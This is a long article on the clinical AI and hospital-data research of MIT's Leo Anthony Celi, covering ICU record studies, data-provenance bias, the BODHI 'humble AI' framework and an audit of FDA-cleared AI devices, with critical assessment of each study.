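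The researchers intended the event mainly to teach, but they did not measure what anyone learned. They report that discussions between clinicians and data specialists improved understanding, but they base this on informal observation, and all the participants are co-authors of the paper. To show a lasting effect, they would need to test participants before and after the event, compare them with similar people who did not attend, and check months later whether they examined their own models differently. The researchers propose some evaluation of this kind for future events. Ten of the 26 people who registered dropped out or never took part, so the remaining 16 were probably more interested than most.

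### Courses and textbooks

Celi also teaches these skills in two MIT courses. HST.936 covers the use of information technology to improve health care around the world, and an online version opened in February 2017. HST.953 covers research with electronic health records, and Celi's team modelled it on the datathons. Students work in teams of four to six for a semester, which gives them time to find faults in the data that a team at a weekend datathon might miss. According to MIT Critical Data, Celi taught HST.953 with Ghassemi in autumn 2021.

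He has helped edit three open-access textbooks. *Secondary Analysis of Electronic Health Records* (2016) explains how to prepare and analyse hospital data, with code readers can run. Readers have downloaded it more than a million times, according to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, and it is available in Mandarin, Spanish, Korean and Portuguese. *Global Health Informatics* (2017) accompanies HST.936. *Leveraging Data Science for Global Health* came out in 2020.

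### Three studies of hospital records

Much of Celi's research begins with a doctor's question and a search for someone who can analyse the data. Three early examples are observational studies, in which researchers compare patients without deciding who gets which treatment. As in the anticoagulation case, patients who get a drug may differ from those who don't, so a link between the drug and a bad outcome does not prove that the drug caused it.

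Ghassemi was developing machine-learning methods in Szolovits's laboratory when Celi asked her whether SSRIs, a common class of antidepressants, affected survival in the ICU. In *Leveraging a Critical Care Database* (2014), Ghassemi, Marshall and colleagues compared 2,471 MIMIC patients who had taken SSRIs or closely related drugs before admission with 12,238 who had not. They adjusted for age, severity of illness, other diseases and the use of ventilators and drugs that raise blood pressure. The odds of dying in hospital were 19 percent higher in the antidepressant group, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 2 to 40 percent. If 10 percent of the other patients died, about 11.7 percent of the antidepressant group would die.

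The drugs may not be the reason, because the people who take them are ill, and depression itself could reduce their chance of survival. Mortality was higher with drugs that block serotonin reuptake more strongly, which is some evidence that the drugs have an effect, but doctors may choose different drugs for different kinds of patients.

Later studies disagree. *Pre-intensive care unit use of selective serotonin reuptake inhibitors and mortality* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) linked SSRI use to increased mortality in critically ill adults with mental disorders. It only partly confirms the 2014 result, because its data came from MIMIC-IV and so from the same hospital. Oh and Song (2026), in *Pre-admission prescription of selective serotonin reuptake inhibitors and mortality in critical illness*, found the opposite in South Korea. They matched 128,075 patients who had SSRI prescriptions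 with the same number who did not, and 15.6 percent of the SSRI group died within 30 days, compared with 16.2 percent of the others. With so many patients, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but the groups may still have differed in ways the study missed. The 2014 result is therefore a poor reason to take a patient off an antidepressant.

In the second study, *Proton-Pump Inhibitor Use Is Associated with Low Serum Magnesium Concentrations* (2013), Danziger, William and colleagues studied proton-pump inhibitors (PPIs), which reduce stomach acid, and magnesium, which the heart and nerves need to work properly. Among 11,490 ICU admissions, they found a link between PPIs and low magnesium only in the 3,286 patients who also took diuretics, drugs that increase urine output. In this group, 15.6 percent of PPI users had low magnesium, compared with 11.0 percent of patients who took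 no acid-reducing drug. After adjustment, PPI users had 54 percent higher odds of low magnesium, though the average difference in magnesium was only about 1.5 percent of a normal level. Chief Healthcare Executive instead says the study showed that diuretics can dangerously lower magnesium levels.

The researchers found no link between low magnesium and H2 blockers, which doctors prescribe for similar stomach complaints. They also found no link between PPIs and phosphate, another mineral that depends on diet. These results make it less likely that stomach disease or poor eating explains the link between PPIs and low magnesium. But the records did not show how long patients had taken PPIs or at what dose, and only 229 diuretic users were on H2 blockers.

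Kenneth Mukamal, a physician at Beth Israel Deaconess and a co-author, had doubted that software could reliably find patients' earlier medicines in doctors' notes. He had a resident compare 100 charts with the results of Celi's method, and told Chief Healthcare Executive that the algorithm was "almost perfect". He also said the study had directly changed how doctors across the United States prescribe PPIs. This claim is harder to accept without prescribing data, because the US Food and Drug Administration had already warned about PPIs and magnesium in March 2011.

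The third question came from Robert Stretch, then a resident at Beth Israel Deaconess, who wanted to know whether "boarding" ICU patients was dangerous. When an ICU is full, staff may board a patient in another specialty's ICU, where the nurses have different training. Celi put Stretch in touch with a machine-learning specialist, and within 48 hours they had the core of a research team.

In *Effect of Boarding on Mortality in ICUs* (2018), Stretch, della Penna and colleagues studied 8,429 patients at one US hospital, including 1,871 boarders. They used an instrumental variable, a factor that influences where a patient is placed and affects survival only through that placement. How full the home unit is might be such a factor, provided that crowding does not harm patients in other ways. Boarders had an 18 percent higher risk of dying in the ICU (confidence interval 1 to 38 percent). The estimate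 applies to patients whose placement depended on the instrument and may not hold for those whom staff would have boarded anyway.

Another group's study from the same month, *Impact of outlier status on critical care patient outcomes* (2018), concluded that boarding did not increase mortality, but its evidence was too imprecise to rule out harm. For patients who spent only part of their stay outside the home unit, the odds of dying in hospital could have been anywhere from 20 percent lower to more than three times as high.

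### How the group works

Celi is not the first author of any of these three papers. He often supplied a question or found the right people, and Chief Healthcare Executive reported that he was involved in about 25 projects at a time. Szolovits supplied expertise in computing, and Ghassemi came from Szolovits's laboratory. David Stone, a physician at the University of Virginia, has written with Celi since at least 2013 and co-wrote the antidepressant study. Stone told Cosgriff and colleagues that doctors tend to act, observe and adjust, while engineers prefer to plan the whole process in advance, which can make it hard for them to work together.

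Judy Gichoya of Emory University is a more recent collaborator. She was the first author of a 2022 paper with Celi on how AI can recognise a patient's race from medical images, according to MIT Critical Data. She says the consortium's members design projects to produce several papers, which gives more people a chance to be first or last author. This helps junior researchers, but it also makes a long publication list a poor guide to how much work any one member, including Celi, did.

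These descriptions come from people who stayed. Celi said that "there is a lot of self-selection by way of the datathon", and people who found the events less useful are unlikely to appear in an article about the group.

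## Posts, research and public positions, 2021–2026

In late 2026 Celi holds posts at MIT, Harvard, a hospital and a journal. MIT lists him as senior research scientist and as clinical research director of the Laboratory for Computational Physiology (LCP), where his job is to bring together doctors who have clinical questions and data scientists who can look for answers in hospital records. Many biographies, including one further down the same MIT page, still call him a principal research scientist, which is the lower of the two ranks at MIT. He had reached the senior rank by July 2025, when *Changing the conversation in health care*, an article from MIT's School of Humanities, Arts, and Social Sciences, used the newer title.

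Celi is a staff physician in pulmonary, critical care and sleep medicine at Beth Israel Deaconess, where he still treats ICU patients. Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health also lists him as an associate program director in the hospital's department of medicine, a role that usually involves training junior doctors. He is a part-time associate professor at Harvard Medical School and an instructor at Harvard's public health school. PLOS's *Editors-in-Chief* lists him as editor-in-chief of *PLOS Digital Health*, an open-access journal that has published at least three of his own papers since 2022.

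He also leads MIT's Language/AI Incubator with Per Urlaub, who directs the institute's Global Languages program. The incubator, which held its first colloquium in May 2025, studies how generative AI affects communication across languages and cultures, especially between patients and doctors. Urlaub had joined one of Celi's working groups, on the metaphors people use for pain. Hospitals often record pain as a number from one to ten, and a model trained on those numbers would treat the same score alike whatever the patient's culture. MIT SHASS reports the team's concern that such scales may not carry over between cultures.

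### From pooling records to questioning them

Around 2017, Celi wrote about the anticoagulation case on his MIT page. He hoped that doctors could one day consult the records of similar patients for every test and treatment, and called this "clinical informatics without walls". At the time, the main obstacle seemed to be a shortage of records.

He already doubted that one model would suit every hospital. His thesis was based on that doubt, and in 2020 he co-wrote a paper called *The myth of generalisability in clinical research and machine learning in health care*. But a local model still depends on the hospital's records to represent its patients fairly, and he later questioned whether they do. In May 2026 he told a panel on the Boston broadcaster GBH that the people who develop AI models "have no clue" about their data, according to MIT News' *Clip GBH Curiosity Desk AI in Medicine*. In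 September he told Borfitz that he had been naïve to expect digital records to produce medical knowledge suited to each part of the world. He said models trained on these records learn how staff collect data, from whom and with what devices, instead of learning about the disease or the person.

He gave Borfitz three examples about data provenance, or how a dataset came to be. A Canadian researcher found that staff were more likely to round the birthweights of premature Black infants to the nearest half unit than those of white infants. In a study Celi took part in, ICU staff did not routinely use the standard positions for chest X-rays, which made AI more likely to misread the images. The third study was of heart failure patients taking diuretics, which doctors judge partly by how much weight a patient loses each day as fluid leaves the body. Staff weighed patients with limited English at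 irregular times, perhaps whenever an interpreter or relative was there, so a change in weight could reflect the time of day as much as the drug.

Celi's claim goes too far if taken literally. When Röösli and colleagues tested a MIMIC mortality model at Stanford, it still ranked patients fairly well, so it had learned something about illness that held in a second hospital. It is easier to defend the weaker claim that a model learns about both the patients and the record-keeping, and that its developers cannot easily separate the two.

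*Sources of bias in artificial intelligence that perpetuate healthcare disparities* (Celi, Cellini and colleagues, 2022) examined whose records clinical AI models use. The researchers searched PubMed, the main index of medical papers, for clinical AI research published in 2019 and found 30,576 articles. They screened 2,000 by hand, then used these to train a language model to pick out the original studies on humans, and it selected 7,314. They drew two random samples of 300 from that set and looked up the country each dataset came from.

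Of the 505 papers that named a source, 40.8 percent used data from the United States and 13.7 percent from China. The United States came first by a wide margin in both samples, but its share is uncertain because it was 48.8 percent in one and 32.7 percent in the other. If the researchers had labelled both samples the same way, a gap that large would occur by chance less than once in a thousand tries. One sample includes four datasets from North Korea, as many as from France, which suggests some labelling errors.

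The review covers only English-language papers from one year. It counts where data came from but doesn't test any models, so it gives a reason to expect worse predictions elsewhere without measuring them. Celi and his co-authors recommended building data systems in poorer countries in the long run. Until then, they wanted researchers to test and recalibrate models locally before anyone used them on patients.

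### Lactate testing in sepsis

More data from more countries would not help if hospitals measure some patients less often than others. In *Potential source of bias in AI models* (2025), Pradhan, Haug and colleagues, including Celi, looked for such differences in testing in MIMIC-IV. They chose lactate, which builds up in the blood when tissues are short of oxygen, because doctors use it to diagnose septic shock.

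Suppose that 100 men and 100 women have sepsis, and that 40 in each group have high lactate. If doctors happen to test 80 percent of the men and 50 percent of the women, the records will show high lactate in 32 men and 20 women. Developers often fill in a normal value for a missing test, assuming that doctors skip tests they expect to be normal. A model trained this way would treat the other 8 men and 20 women with high lactate as having normal lactate, and would probably underestimate their risk. If developers leave the gaps unfilled, a model can learn to treat the test order itself as a sign of danger, because doctors order tests when they are worried. The model will then repeat any tendency among doctors to worry less about certain patients. Pradhan and colleagues cite a 2017 study in which 49 of 107 risk tools did not account for missing data.

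They studied 15,601 adults with sepsis who spent at least a day in the ICU, and adjusted for differences such as age and severity of illness. The table compares each racial or ethnic group with white patients, and women with men. A ratio of 1 means no difference, so a 95 percent confidence interval that includes 1 is compatible with no difference.

| Group | Odds of a test on the first day | Rate of testing over the stay |
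|---|---|---|
| Black patients | 1.19 (1.06–1.34) | 1.01 (0.94–1.09) |
| Asian patients | 1.08 (0.93–1.24) | 1.08 (0.95–1.23) |
| Hispanic patients | 0.98 (0.89–1.08) | 1.12 (0.99–1.26) |
| Women | 1.02 (0.96–1.09) | 0.94 (0.90–0.98) |

The differences are small. If doctors tested 60 percent of white patients on the first day, they would test about 64 percent of comparable Black patients. Women had 94 tests for every 100 in comparable men. Limited English made no clear difference. By far the largest gap was between patients with planned admissions and the rest, since staff tested the planned admissions 70 percent more often. Many of them were probably recovering from surgery, after which blood tests tend to follow a schedule. A model could therefore mistake frequent testing for a sign of a good prognosis. (The paper's discussion section states this result backwards, along with a smaller one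 for private insurance.)

The first-day result is also questionable because the paper's description of the 15,601 patients lists no missing lactate values for that day. If every patient had a test, there would be no untested patients to compare them with, so either the description is wrong or it covers only part of the group.

The study weakly supports Celi's broader warning. It shows that testing depends on more than how ill a patient is, but the researchers found little difference by race in this hospital and did not train a model to see whether the differences they found would affect its predictions. The study better supports their recommendation to check how staff collected each measurement before building a model on it.

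### BODHI

Celi's group has also tried to change how AI behaves when its data are poor, through BODHI (Bridging, Open, Discerning, Humble, Inquiring). Sebastián Cajas Ordoñez, Castro, Celi and colleagues introduced it in January 2026 in *Beyond overconfidence*, basing their argument on psychological theories of curiosity and research on other species. An engineering version followed in March in *BMJ Health & Care Informatics*, with Cajas Ordoñez, of MIT Critical Data, as lead author and Celi as senior author.

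Celi and his colleagues worry that doctors trust AI too much when it sounds confident. MIT News' *How to create “humble” AI* cites earlier research in which ICU physicians deferred to AI they considered reliable even when their own intuition disagreed. Celi said that AI now serves as "an oracle" and could instead be "a coach".

Under the framework, a system first estimates how certain it is of a diagnosis. It does this with the Epistemic Virtue Score, which Janan Arslan and Kurt Benke of the University of Melbourne developed to adjust the system's confidence for the complexity of the case. The system then compares its confidence with the evidence it has. If the confidence is too high, it pauses, warns the doctor and asks for a particular test or a missing part of the patient's history, or suggests calling a specialist. The response depends on both confidence and the difficulty of the case:

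| | High confidence | Low confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Routine case | Proceed and monitor | Ask for more information and review |
| Complex case | Stay watchful and consider alternatives | Hand over to a human expert |

The first step is hard because a model may assign as much certainty to a false pattern it has learned as to a true one, so its certainty estimate may not reveal the mistake. The January paper therefore also calls for checks on whether a patient resembles those in the training data. These checks would help with a rare disease or an unfamiliar population, but less with the untested women in the lactate example, who would look like ordinary patients with normal results.

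The available test results are for a simpler version that gives an existing language model extra instructions. MIT Critical Data's *BODHI Framework* reports preliminary results on HealthBench Hard, a set of difficult health conversations. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini sought more context in 97.3 percent of cases with the instructions, compared with 7.8 percent without them, and its overall score for clinical quality rose by 16.6 percentage points.

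The first figure mainly shows that the model follows an instruction to ask questions. A system that asks in nearly every case could also waste doctors' time, and they may start to ignore it. The rise in overall quality is more encouraging, though HealthBench scores include credit for seeking context, so part of the gain may be the same improvement counted twice. GPT-4.1 mini is a small model from 2025, and newer models may benefit less from the instructions. A more useful trial would give doctors the same cases with and without BODHI and compare how often they reach the right diagnosis.

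In March, MIT News reported that Celi's team was building the framework into AI systems based on MIMIC and introducing it to clinicians at Beth Israel Lahey Health, the group that includes his hospital. Neither MIT News nor MIT Critical Data reports any use of the framework in patient care.

### The study of FDA-authorised devices

In August 2026, Celi and five co-authors published *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues, 2026), which examined every AI device that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised by December 5, 2025. Most reached the market through the 510(k) route, which requires a company to show that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale, but not that patients do better.

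The older device may have entered the market in the same way. Rodrigo Gameiro, a physician who works with Celi, is tracing these chains. He told Borfitz that one recent approval led back to a device that was already on sale when the modern rules began in 1976 and had been allowed to stay on the market.

Abulibdeh and colleagues first ran an automated PubMed search that combined the names of devices and manufacturers with words such as "mortality" and "readmission". They then used software to collect trial registration numbers from the FDA's 510(k) summaries and searched PubMed for papers that cited those numbers.

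They linked 34 devices, or 2.5 percent, to trials they describe as registered and prospective, meaning planned before data collection, although their own table classes four of the 34 as retrospective. Twelve had posted results, and twelve had led to a peer-reviewed paper. They found trials for 3 of the 1,059 radiology devices, which make up 78 percent of all the devices. Most trials measured diagnostic accuracy. Only three had a main endpoint that patients would experience directly, such as death, serious illness or the ability to live independently.

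This method could miss many trials because it finds one only if the company's 510(k) summary gives the registration number. A trial that began after clearance could therefore be missed. Some summaries were not available in full, and unregistered studies did not count. MASAI, a large randomised trial of AI in Swedish breast screening, appears to be missing. The FDA has cleared the software it tested, and Abulibdeh and colleagues cite the trial in their introduction, but their table lists no trial conducted solely in one country outside the United States.

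Other researchers have found more testing. FMAI Hub's *Nearly Half of FDA-Approved AI Devices Do Not Meet Clinical Validation Requirements* describes an earlier study of 521 devices, in which 28 percent had been validated prospectively and 22 devices had been tested in randomised trials. About 146 devices therefore had prospective evidence, four times as many as in the newer study, which covered a much longer list. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (2025), by Windecker and colleagues, found clinical performance studies for 505 of 903 devices, as reported in Hayes's *Data lacking for AI-enabled medical devices cleared by FDA* (2025).

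The figure of three has better support, because *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, an analysis of 691 devices cleared by 2023, also found patient outcomes for only three. Companies have therefore tested many AI devices for accuracy but very few for their effect on health. Abulibdeh and colleagues did not compare these devices with non-AI devices, so it is unclear whether the problem is specific to AI. Some AI devices, such as software that only sharpens an image, may not need an outcome trial.

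### The three-stage rule and the response

Abulibdeh and colleagues propose that companies produce evidence in three stages. Before clearance, a company would test its device on existing records from varied patient groups and report the results by group. Around the time of clearance, it would follow at least 500 patients in ordinary care to check safety and ease of use. After clearance, it would run a trial of at least 2,000 patients at several hospitals and measure outcomes such as survival.

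The numbers need more justification. The researchers defend the threshold of 500 partly by pointing out that 73.5 percent of existing trials fall below it, which doesn't show that 500 is enough. Even 2,000 is not always enough. Suppose half the patients in a trial of that size receive care with the device, and 10 percent of the others die. The trial would have an 80 percent chance of detecting a benefit only if the device cut the death rate to about 6.5 percent, a reduction of about a third, which few diagnostic tools could achieve. For the same chance of detecting a benefit among 200 patients from a minority group, the device would have to prevent about nine in ten deaths.

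Celi told Borfitz that his team proposed the rule reluctantly, as a condition of publication, and meant it to provoke other ideas.

That condition suggests that somebody at the journal pressed the researchers, which matters because Celi is the journal's editor-in-chief. The paper lists an affiliation with Yonsei University in South Korea that matches none of its six authors. It probably belongs to the editor who handled the paper, in which case Celi did not judge his own work. HealthDay (2026) reports one competing interest, an author's paid consulting for the Collaborative Institutional Training Initiative, which provides courses in research ethics. It does not name the author or mention Celi's editorship. Readers should know about the editorship, but the main protection against bias is that the researchers published their list of devices and trials for others to check.

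Neither HealthDay's coverage of the study nor AuntMinnie's *Most FDA-cleared AI medical devices not tested on patient outcomes* quotes a reply from the FDA or a manufacturer. The researchers told AuntMinnie that a lack of public evidence "is not proof the FDA is asleep", because the agency also monitors devices through reports from manufacturers and its MAUDE database of adverse events. They say clinicians have no access to either, although anyone can search MAUDE online. After the earlier study of 521 devices, AuntMinnie's *Commercial AI devices lack clinical validation, study finds* noted that the FDA was working on ways to make information about AI products more transparent.

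### Testing the hospital as well as the model

By September 2026, Celi was arguing that even a much stricter FDA would solve little of the problem. He told Borfitz that certification is "only 1% of what needs to happen", and that he and his colleagues had urged FDA officials to look at the health systems that use AI as well as the models. In his view, hospitals should keep measuring whether patients do better after adopting a model, and start again if they don't.

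The reasoning is sound. Two hospitals could install the same sepsis alarm with the same AUC, but if nurses at one respond within ten minutes and nurses at the other are too busy to respond for three hours, only the first hospital's alarm is likely to save lives. Abulibdeh and colleagues also cite the Epic Sepsis Model, in use at more than half of US hospitals, which missed 67 percent of patients with sepsis while raising alarms for 18 percent of all patients. Epic had sold it without FDA clearance, so stricter clearance rules would not have stopped it, but a local test might have.

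Celi's other example is the pulse oximeter, a clip that estimates blood oxygen by shining light through the skin. Doctors have reported since the 1970s that it works less well on people of colour. According to Borfitz, a 2013 FDA policy accepted test groups in which 15 percent were people of colour, and a 2025 draft would require 25 percent to have the darkest skin. Celi doesn't think a higher quota will fix the process that produced the first quota. He wanted to find out who had settled on 15 percent and why, but says his group met obstacles.

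He is less clear about who would do the new work. He accepts that a hospital cannot hire the ten data scientists and engineers it probably needs, and suggests that students could help. But students would need access to confidential records and someone to check their analysis, and the hospital would have to act on their findings. The FDA regulates devices and their makers, but has little say over hospital staffing. Celi is also sceptical of checklists, because "humans are natural gamers", although in his own paper he asks journals to enforce two of them. He reports that at a meeting convened by the US Department of Health and Human Services, officials and researchers admitted that they did not know how to evaluate medical AI, which he found "refreshing".
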